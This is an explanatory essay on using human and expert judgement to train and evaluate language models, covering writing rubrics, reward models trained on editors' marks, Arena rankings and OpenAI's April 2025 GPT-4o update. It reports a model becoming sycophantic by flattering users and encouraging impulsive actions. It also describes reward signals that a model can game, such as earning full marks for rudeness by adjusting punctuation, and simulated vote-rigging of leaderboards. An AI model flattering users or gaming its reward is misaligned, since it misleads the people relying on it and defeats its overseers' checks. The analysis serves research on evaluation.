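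Three false alarms among five winners would still be very unlikely if the errors were independent, but they might share a cause. New Statesman's *Don’t blame AI for bad writing* (2026) cites research finding that words typical of chatbots have spread into everyday speech, so some people may now write more like chatbots without using one. A detector could then make the same mistake about several recent stories, even if it had rarely been wrong about older ones.

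NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) mentions a 2023 study in which many AI detectors wrongly flagged the work of non-native English writers. Most studies of Pangram, a newer detector, haven't found this problem. But people can still use an accurate detector unfairly if they mainly check stories by certain writers. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, warns against accusing anyone based on a detector alone.

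If the writers did not use AI, the judges were right about who wrote the stories, and many confident readers were wrong. If the writers did use it, the judges failed to notice, but their main job was to find the best story. Trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment also tended to prefer the fine-tuned models' passages, so preferring an AI text isn't in itself a sign of careless reading.

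We also can't tell from the winners how well judges usually recognise AI writing, because nobody knows how many AI stories the judges rejected. If 780 of the Commonwealth entries had come from chatbots and the first readers had rejected 99% of them, about eight would still have reached the longlist of 200, even though a human story would have been nearly three times as likely to get through. Picking five stories from thousands also resembles best-of-n sampling, where the highest-scoring answer may win partly because of a weakness in the judge.

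The arguments about quality are more informative, because experienced readers took opposite sides. A Commonwealth judge praised one of the disputed stories for its "restraint and quiet authority", while the critic in New Statesman complained that something was softly humming or silent in almost every sentence. In The Straits Times' *AI stories aren't inevitably 'not art'*, a columnist who has judged prizes found the story's comparisons unintentionally funny and thought its quality mattered more than whether AI had written it. A former regional winner was furious that the foundation stood by its decision, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

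These critics knew about the accusation when they wrote, but the judges had chosen the story before anyone made the accusation. A fairer comparison would be to show new expert readers the story alongside other entries, without telling them which one had won or which one a detector had flagged.

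## Turning expert judgement of writing into a training signal

After choosing expert readers, a developer has to record their judgement in a form that a program can learn from. Asking them to describe good writing may not be enough. For most experts in Lin and colleagues' study, a model predicted their scores less accurately when it was given the criteria they said they used.

Suppose a novelist reads a chatbot's story about a father and daughter at a restaurant and dislikes a phrase about the hum of conversation mingling with the clinking of chopsticks. She could choose another story over this one, highlight the phrase and label it a cliché, or rewrite the phrase. She could also answer a list of questions about the whole story, including whether it is free of clichés.

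| What the expert does | What the record keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Answers set questions | Which qualities the text has or lacks | Where the fault is, and any quality the questions leave out |
| Edits the text | Where the fault is, and one way to fix it | Why the new version is better, and faults that editing can't fix |
| Marks passages | Where the fault is, and what kind it is | What the writer should have written instead |
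| Compares two texts | Which text is better overall | The reasons |

### Fourteen questions about a short story

*Art or Artifice?* (2023) describes an attempt to turn expert taste into yes-or-no questions. Eight people who write or teach writing proposed ways to measure four aspects of creativity from the Torrance test, a psychological test of creative thinking. They first worked from memory, then refined their ideas after reading a *New Yorker* story. The researchers sorted the 126 proposals into 14 groups and kept one question for each.

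| Aspect | Questions, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Does the story speed up and slow down time well? Does it balance scenes with summary? Does it use idiom, metaphor or allusion in a sophisticated way? Does the ending feel earned? Do the parts form a satisfying whole? |
| Flexibility | Does it present different points of view convincingly, even those of unlikeable characters? Does it balance inner life with outward action? Are its turns both surprising and appropriate? |
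| Originality | Would an average reader get a new idea from it? Is it free of clichés? Is its form original? |
| Elaboration | Is its world believable to the senses? Is each character complex enough? Does it have a meaning beneath the surface? |

Six of the eight participants proposed a question about character development, but only one, a lecturer in creative writing, proposed one about endings. The same lecturer contributed to nine other groups, so the list may lean towards one person's taste. For each group's question, the researchers used the best-articulated proposal, which they identified by word count.

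Ten new experts then applied the questions to 48 stories. Twelve were by *New Yorker* authors such as Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of those twelve. Three experts judged each story, and *Art or Artifice?* reports an average kappa of 0.41, which is moderate agreement. These stories should have been fairly easy to agree about, because Murakami's published work is much better than a 2023 chatbot's. Experts might agree less about stories of similar quality.

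The researchers also had language models answer the questions, and no model's verdicts correlated positively with the experts'. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, although Sun (2026), in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, a newsletter post about her reporting for *The Atlantic*, writes that both the experts and the model graders reached a high level of consensus. If the models did agree with one another, they did not agree on the experts' view.

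A good story can also fail some of the questions. *Art or Artifice?* uses Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants" as an example of hidden meaning, because a couple discuss an abortion without naming it. But the story is almost entirely dialogue, so a strict grader could fail it for neglecting the characters' inner lives. The researchers therefore recommend counting how many questions a story passes and giving little weight to any single failure.

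### When a quality becomes a count

To train a language model on a rubric like this, a developer could have a model grader answer every question about every story the model writes, then combine the answers into a reward:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₄c₁₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₄)

Each c is 1 if the story passes that question and 0 if it fails, and each w is the weight the developer gives that question. With equal weights, each question counts for about 7% of the total, so a few sophisticated metaphors add as much to the score as a good ending.

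Rubrics go wrong when they replace a quality that is hard to judge with something easy to count. Sun spoke to a "Writing Evaluator" for the data company Scale AI who was told to measure tone by counting exclamation marks and to grade fan fiction on its "factuality".

Suppose a rubric for polite emails allows at most two exclamation marks. An email that reads "Your report is useless." passes, while a warm note of thanks with three exclamation marks fails. Two raters will nearly always count the same number, so the criterion is extremely reliable, but it has little validity as a measure of politeness. A company that keeps only the criteria on which its raters agree will tend to end up with criteria like this one. Training then makes the problem worse, because a model can change its punctuation much more easily than its tone, and can earn full marks while still being rude.

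Sun replies that nobody is forcing the laboratories to have philistines write their rubrics, and that a more sophisticated expert could write better ones. The 14 questions support her, since none of them can be answered by counting. She also wrote her own rubric for Claude to use when editing her drafts, and gave Claude her past writing and her goals. She considers the resulting editor as good as many human editors she has worked with. This is one writer's opinion of a tool she built to suit her own taste, and a rubric that produces useful comments on a draft may not produce a score that stays reliable when a model is trained to raise it.

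Even a better rubric needs a competent grader. Deciding whether a twist is "surprising and appropriate" takes nearly as much judgement as deciding whether the story is good, and a grader without that judgement can't apply the rubric reliably. Experts could do the grading themselves, but at $5 an attempt, the 256,000 attempts in InstructGPT's last stage of training would have cost about $1.3 million to grade.

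### What editors change

Experts who edit a text can show what they want without describing it. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The resulting collection, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits, about 7.6 per paragraph. The writers worked from a list of seven kinds of fault that professional writers had found in AI prose, including clichés, purple prose, poor sentence structure and unnecessary exposition. None of the three models wrote better than the others.

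The restaurant story is one of their examples. In the draft, the chef greets the father and daughter with a nod, "acknowledging our consistency without words". This creates a mood but gives no reason for it. The edited sentence goes on to explain that they have been doing this for two years, since her mother died and she became the only woman in her father's life.

The researchers argue that edits are more informative than comparisons. Two separately written stories can differ in hundreds of ways, and both may be poor, so choosing one does little to show what to improve. An edited paragraph differs from its draft only where the writer changed something. A draft and its edited version can serve as a preference pair only if the edit is an improvement, so the researchers had experts rank the versions. The experts largely preferred paragraphs edited by other writers, followed by paragraphs edited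 by a language model, with the untouched drafts last.

Editing is limited by the draft. Removing clichés from a paragraph with a dull idea makes the prose cleaner, but the idea is still dull. LAMP also consists of single paragraphs, so models cannot learn from it how to end a story.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used LAMP to train what they call Writing Quality Reward Models. They trained on 1,000 pairs, showing the model each pair in both orders so that it couldn't learn to favour a position. The best version also learned from the 1-to-10 scores for each paragraph before and after editing. They tested it on five sets of pairs, four judged by experts and one by the public. The table shows how often it and three other systems picked the preferred text. Pangram is the AI detector that flagged the disputed prize stories.

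| What the pairs compare | Trained on edits | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts and AI texts | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Stories from *Art or Artifice?* | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions (LAMP) | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Award-winning authors and writing students | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers, by public vote | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
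| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% | 65.0% |

The average of 74.3% overstates how well the reward model judges quality. Pangram only detects AI text, yet it averages 65%, because the human text in the first set seems always to be the preferred one. Without that set, the reward model averages 68%, o3 63% and Pangram 56%. The reward model has therefore learned more than how to spot AI text, but its lead over o3 is small. Most of that lead comes from the LAMP pairs, which reflect the same kind of editing the model was trained on.

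The two general-purpose models are more worrying as judges. GPT-4o picked the AI text over the human one more than nine times in ten. o3, a newer model that reasons before it answers, did well on the stories from *Art or Artifice?*, so the 2023 graders' poor results on that set are out of date. But it chose the less preferred version of the LAMP paragraphs more than half the time. A developer who tested o3 only on *New Yorker* stories would have trusted it too much.

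The last row shows that the reward model trained on expert edits predicted public votes no better than chance. This is weak evidence that experts and the public have different tastes, because the votes cover a much broader range of text than literary paragraphs, they may be noisy, and none of the four systems got above 60%.

### Marking passages

Marking a passage takes less skill than rewriting it, and can cover faults that have no quick fix. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people from fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI text. They reduced the answers to seven faults: low density of information, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence and the wrong tone. Professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search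 queries, decided whether each text was slop, and highlighted any passages with these faults.

All three editors who did most of the work marked a passage about Roman physicians repairing the faces of gladiators as irrelevant to its article. Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. But the editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop, with kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs.

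Slop was the less common verdict, which lowers kappa, but agreement was still only 0.07 to 0.21 on a measure that corrects for this. The editors seem to have noticed similar passages but disagreed about how much they mattered. The overlap figures are not corrected for chance, so they may overstate the agreement. The editors often gave the same passage different labels, even after three rounds of discussion. They agreed much more on factual errors than on structure or tone.

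A developer could reasonably use the highlighted passages and ignore the overall slop labels. Texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to be labelled slop, and each of the seven faults made that label more likely. Which faults mattered most depended on the purpose of the text. Tone and relevance mattered most in news articles, while facts and structure mattered most in answers to queries. A single set of penalties for all kinds of writing would not account for these differences.

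Language models were poor substitutes for the editors. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the editors' full guide, but the models agreed with the editors only about as often as expected by chance. The models called between 3% and 8% of texts slop, while the editors called about a third slop. When GPT-5 had to highlight the passages, editors had marked only about 14% of the text it picked, and it found 11% of all the text they had marked. After training on editors' marks, a small model, Qwen-7B, raised these figures to 32% and 30%. They are still low, but they suggest that a few hundred marked texts can teach a small model something that a much larger one doesn't learn from written instructions.

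The editors earned $35 to $45 an hour and took 10 to 15 minutes to mark an article, so each article cost about $6 to $11. The trained readers in the experiment with literary imitations earned $7.50 per comparison. Most of the expense comes from having an expert read the text, so a developer who has paid for that may as well ask for more than a verdict.

### Comparisons, and reward models that reason first

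*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test built from expert scores. Twenty language models answered writing prompts, from poems to eulogies, in English and Chinese. The researchers removed answers with serious mistakes, then had eleven raters, each with eight hours of training, score the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. They kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three raters favoured the same answer, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

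On these pairs, four reward models of the kind used in RLHF picked the preferred answer 52.7% of the time on average. A model that writes out its reasoning before deciding reached 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect mistakes, and that judging style may require explicit reasoning.

The evidence is stronger for the first point than for the second. The 81.8% is one reasoning model's best result, and it covers only English. The three reasoning models averaged about 65% across both languages, and one scored 50.3% in Chinese. The best ordinary model scored 62.6% in English, level with the second-best reasoning model. General-purpose models that reason did not do well either, and o3 scored 48.1% in English. Something else about the top model, such as its training data, may explain much of its success.

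There are smaller problems too. Two of the ordinary models have identical published English results in seven of eight genres. This looks like a copying error, although leaving one of them out barely changes the average. The preferred and rejected answers were also only loosely matched for length. In English, the preferred answers varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones. Some of the large swings between genres may reflect only a few texts. One model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another 81.8%, which correspond to 2 and 9 out of 11.

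*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used a much cheaper source of comparisons, the votes on a Reddit forum for stories written in response to prompts. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers used only pairs in which the story with more votes had appeared later. They also required each story to have at least ten votes and the two vote counts to differ clearly. The longer story still won in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

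This left 43,827 pairs for training. Reward models trained on them correctly predicted the votes on newer stories 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training. Cleaning the data improved accuracy more than using extra pairs did. A small reward model trained on over a million pairs, without the correction for length, levelled off at 70% and usually preferred the longer story.

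However, the model learned the taste of that forum. The researchers read a sample of winning stories and found many twists, punchlines and jokes. In one very short winner, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens the microphone, pours out the shampoo and washes her hair. A model trained to please these voters might well add a twist to a story that doesn't need one.

Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model on the five sets of pairs from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. It picked the preferred version of the LAMP paragraphs only 47.8% of the time. Reddit votes seem to have taught it little about the faults of AI prose, which is unsurprising because people wrote nearly all the stories it learned from. On the pairs from award-winning authors and writing students, where people wrote both texts, it scored 66.8%, almost the same as the model trained on expert edits.

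A version of the LitBench model that wrote an explanation before choosing scored 72%, six points below the versions that didn't. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu found the opposite with LAMP. Adding explanations to the training data of one Llama reward model raised its average from 57.6% to 70.2%, though it scored slightly lower when it had to write the explanations itself. One reason may be the source of the explanations. The LitBench model learned to imitate those of GPT-4.1, which predicted the votes only 70% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the LAMP explanations, after two professional writers had supplied examples. A model trained on a weak judge's explanations may learn that judge's mistakes, but nobody has tested this directly on the same stories.

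### Whether experts preferred what a trained model wrote

A reward model that predicts expert choices is useful only if it leads to better writing. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then ranked the stories with their reward model. Crowd workers, who were not experts, preferred the highest-ranked story to the lowest-ranked one 56.4% of the time. That is a small gain given that the two stories were ranked first and last out of 64.

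*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* comes closer to a real test. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the LAMP edits to list the faults in a draft, rewrite each faulty passage and put the new passages back. They then produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing, and discarded any version that their reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked three versions with no further editing: the draft, a randomly chosen remaining edit, and the edit with the highest score.

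| Version | Average place (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edit with the highest score | 1.58 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

Experts preferred a trained model's writing, at least to the drafts it started from. They ranked the selected edits first in fiction, non-fiction and marketing. When the reward model scored two versions more than three points apart, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one about 80% of the time. When the scores were within half a point, this fell to 55%.

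Most of the improvement came from choosing among the edits. The random edit was only slightly better than the draft, and even it had passed the reward model's filter, so the writers never judged the trained editor's unfiltered work. The experiment also had no comparison group of edits from GPT-4o without the extra training. The earlier LAMP study found that experts preferred a model's edits to its drafts when the model had only been given examples in its prompt, so the benefit of the extra training could be smaller than the ranking suggests.

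These writers compared AI text with AI text. To see how far the models were from good human writing, the researchers retrained their reward model with added paragraphs by award-winning authors, scored 10, and by writing students published in literary magazines, scored 7.5. Given a detailed outline, the best models of early 2025 received a median score of about 7, while students who wrote from the same outline received 8.6. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had trained the reward model to give human writing high scores. Still, they themselves describe the edited text as nowhere near expert quality.

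The versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on authors' books did better against human writers, but they learned from the books, not from anyone's judgement of AI text. The LAMP editor also learned from examples, and the reward model only chose among 20 finished versions. Reinforcement learning would exploit any weakness in that reward model much more, and we can't tell from the nine writers' rankings whether they would still like the results.

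## Human judgements in testing and releasing models

A human judgement can change how a chatbot behaves even if it never becomes training data. Late in development, a laboratory usually has several versions of a model that are about equally good overall, and people's reactions can decide which one it releases and which small changes it keeps. Suppose a laboratory tries ten changes that each make answers 5% longer and ten that each make them 5% shorter. If test users slightly prefer the longer answers each time and the laboratory follows their preference, it keeps only the first ten changes, which together make answers 63% longer.

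Choosing between model versions by human judgement works like best-of-n sampling, but with whole models instead of single answers. It has the same weakness, because the winning version may only be the one that best suits the judges' habits.

### How Arena ranks models

The best-known public test of this kind is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site shows answers from two anonymous models it has picked. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the visitor can continue the conversation and then vote for the first answer, vote for the second, call it a draw or reject both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

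Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, but gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. On its scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R is a model's score. A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 20 points should win 53%. The formula accounts for each opponent's strength, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) reports that 35.7% of the 1.8 million votes Arena had made public by August 2024 were ties.

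### Correcting the ranking for style

Winning answers on Arena tend to be longer and more heavily formatted than losing ones. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. It adds four features to the formula, which are the answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text:

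P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here β is a model's strength, each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A difference of 20 tokens has little effect between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (z = 0.02) but much more between answers of 20 and 40 (z = 0.33). The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together. If a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival with the same formatting, and its extra length alone would have won it 57%, style control ranks it as though it would win about 53%.

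The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. The ranking changed again when Arena later tried adding emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some people had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

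Style control can't show whether voters were wrong to prefer the longer answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality, for example when an answer to a reasoning problem explains its steps. In that case, the correction removes credit the model had earned. Style control also doesn't change the votes, so a company that chooses between versions by their raw share of votes still selects for length.

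An experiment from October 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of an answer's length from its usefulness. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI systems each trained the same base model into an assistant, and people compared the results on a site modelled on Arena. Each system then received the votes on its own model and trained it further. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had come last, with a median answer of 61 tokens. After its second round of training, the median was 508 tokens, and its deficit against a reference model had shrunk from 207 points to 35, even with style control. The longer answers may have been more useful, or style control, which uses a single weight for length, may not work well for extremely short answers.

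### Private tests and published scores

A high place on Arena is good publicity, so companies have a reason to submit whichever version of a model voters like best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about two million Arena contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions there without having to publish all the scores. By their count, Google tested 10 such versions between January and March 2025, and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

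Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, because every score includes some luck. To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, as Arena pointed out in its reply. But a company allowed to choose would publish the higher score. With margins that wide, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

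Arena and its critics disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing several versions but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objects that they chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. Arena is right that a model that was lucky in testing will do worse with later voters.

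New votes won't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between the versions. The researchers also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, a gap that luck alone would not often produce. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help companies find their best model. That is fair if the votes measure quality, but if voters favour emoji even when they don't improve an answer, a company that tests 27 versions will find the one that benefits most from this preference, and that version will still score well after millions more votes.

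Arena also denies favouring large companies. It says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer can submit as many versions as the site can handle, and that it helped Cohere test nine. It promised to label a company's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. Arena's first response said that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. This disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, who thought it didn't address the incentive to test dozens of versions without disclosing the unreleased ones.

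Companies can also train on the data they collect from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In their own experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replies that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would have reacted.

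### The Llama 4 dispute

When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put the model in second place. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison at first assumed this score belonged to the downloadable model, but the announcement attributed it to "an experimental chat version".

Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Style control moved it from second place to fifth. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". The standard version came 32nd when Arena tested it.

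Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that the Llama 4 version it entered on Arena had been optimised for chat. Despite its headline, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta hadn't said that the score didn't apply to the public model.

The fall from 2nd to 32nd doesn't measure how much voters reward emoticons and bold text, because the two versions may have differed in other ways and, as The Decoder cautions, the scores of neighbouring models were often very close. But Meta evidently found it worthwhile to build a version for these voters. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, so the voters' taste shaped Meta's advertising more than its product.

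### Careless and hostile votes

Scores on Arena are so close that a small share of bad votes can change the rankings. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that if 10% of votes came from people who didn't care or who wanted a particular model to win, some models could move by up to five places.

Careless votes should do less harm than hostile ones. Random clicks spread evenly over the models shrink every lead without reversing it, while hostile votes all push in one direction. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that an attacker could change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes, and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) puts the number in the hundreds. The more efficient attacks also used votes in contests without the favoured model,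 since every vote in the Bradley-Terry system can affect other models' scores. Both studies used simulations based on Arena, so they show what an attacker could do, not that anyone has done it. Arena's developers worked on the first study and added defences that make such attacks more expensive.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found that a ranking based on judgements from 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students, was much harder to disturb than rankings based on public votes. The expert dataset was also much smaller, with 3,355 comparisons, so the raters' skill may not be the only reason for the difference.

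### How carefully voters read

Surge AI makes a more basic criticism, claiming that ordinary Arena voters skim for two seconds and then click on whichever answer looks more impressive. Surge sells ratings by professionals, so it stands to gain if laboratories lose faith in free public votes.

Its examples are convincing, though limited. In one, voters compared two answers about baking and chose the one with the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan holds a little over half as much at the same depth. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

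Surge also checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which it presents as voter error. But some of the disagreements may be matters of taste, and Arena's four options leave more room for disagreement than a choice between two answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev's student raters, who had three options, disagreed with one another on 41% of pairs. Surge doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes or whether its reviewers knew how the public had voted. It also gives no timings to support the two-second figure.

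Arena's own founders reported in 2024 that its votes agreed with expert judgement, as *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes, but the differences between models were larger and easier to see then. In *compar:IA*, the designers of the French government's site concede that some users may not read both answers carefully before they vote.

The nearest thing to direct evidence on reading time comes from Huang and colleagues, who counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. They accepted 1,291 of 1,685 votes in their first round. Some of the rejected votes had other problems, so at most 23% of all votes came too quickly. Voters also passed 100 of 102 attention checks, but the decoy in these was an answer on the wrong topic, which a person can spot at a glance. Some voters were attending a research conference and may read more carefully than most people.

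Even among the accepted votes, the longer answer won 72% of the time when voters picked a winner. This share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was at least about seven times as long as the other. Skimming therefore can't fully explain why voters preferred longer answers, unless many of them had time to read but didn't. Some of the short answers in this experiment were also poor.

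*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared votes on the same answers displayed in two ways. When a visitor to compar:IA sent an opening prompt that a model had already answered, the site randomly either had the model write a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored answer all at once. Many stored answers appeared in the data both ways. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial, and to call it incorrect.

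These voters were clearly reacting to something besides the text, but they explained their reaction as a judgement of its content. They didn't necessarily skim, since someone may read a whole answer and still trust it less because it looks like a stock reply. The experiment also covers only prompts that people had sent before, and visitors may care less about the answer to a common opening question than to one of their own. Most chatbots show nearly all their answers gradually, so this distortion should be rare elsewhere.

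An arena can recruit its voters more strictly. *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers to questions about scientific literature, began with 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. They cast 20,832 votes, far fewer than the millions cast on Arena.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Laboratories run similar tests on their own users before a release. OpenAI published two accounts of a case where this went wrong, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

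OpenAI regularly updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It tested many small changes separately, combined the promising ones, and checked the resulting model. The checks included automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, and "vibe checks", in which the company's own experts talked with the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users. It compared their thumbs up and down, their choices between answers and their amount of use with those of users who still had the existing model.

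For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the model more agreeable.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether to trust its testers' unease or the favourable results, and it released the update.

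OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

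The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it partly counted thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. Good results were likely whether the answers had become more helpful or only more flattering. A rating also records only the user's immediate reaction to one answer. A user who asks whether to quit a job may like an enthusiastic reply today and regret following it a month later, but the rating won't reflect that regret.

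The testers, by contrast, spent a lot of time with each new model and knew the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Their unease was the only warning in the process, and OpenAI now calls the decision to overrule it "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers.

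The case is weaker evidence for careful inspection than it first appears. The testers noticed that something was wrong but didn't identify what. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers have felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how reliable that unease is as a warning. If testers dislike something about every new model, blocking releases whenever they feel uneasy would stop good updates as well as bad ones. Ordinary users also helped to expose the problem within days, once there were enough of them. The contrast between testers and users may therefore have less to do with expertise than with what each group was asked and how long it had used the model.

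OpenAI's explanation of the cause is also tentative. The company calls it an "early assessment" and gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how much of the change came from rewarding it based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To measure the effect of that reward, OpenAI could train the same update with and without it, give each version to a separate group of users for a month, and then ask them about the advice they had followed.

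## How much of a model's behaviour human feedback explains

The argument that hurried raters cause the way chatbots write depends on four claims: post-training gives a model its default manner; human judgements supply much of that training; the people who made those judgements were in a hurry and had no special training in the subject; and such judgements favour the traits being explained, such as length, flattery and safe, familiar prose. If one claim is false for a particular trait, raters don't explain that trait. They could be responsible for a model's long answers, for example, but not for the names it gives its characters.

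### Models before and after post-training

Comparing a finished model with its base model, which has only learned to predict text, can show what post-training does. In 2023 Kirk and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF gave less varied answers than models trained on demonstrations, both when answering the same prompt repeatedly and across different prompts. Studies of newer models have mostly found that post-training narrows the range of what a model writes, though the stage at which this happens varies.

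*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions chose 7 far too often, and Meta's post-trained version chose it most of the time. The models also played rock-paper-scissors against a program that was given the probability of each of their possible moves. The program beat the 70-billion-parameter base model in 49% of rounds and Meta's post-trained version in 67%.

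They then held small poetry contests on four everyday topics, with five poems from each of three models. Crowd workers compared the poems in pairs, with separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model won the originality contest on all four topics but did not win the pleasantness contest on any of them.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied fiction using Olmo, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers cut human stories off partway through and had four saved versions of one model finish them: the base model and the versions after demonstrations, preference training and reinforcement learning. The final model's endings moved between topics in more even steps than the endings in *The New Yorker*, and their style varied only about half as much from story to story. The base model's style varied about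 six times as much as the human authors'.

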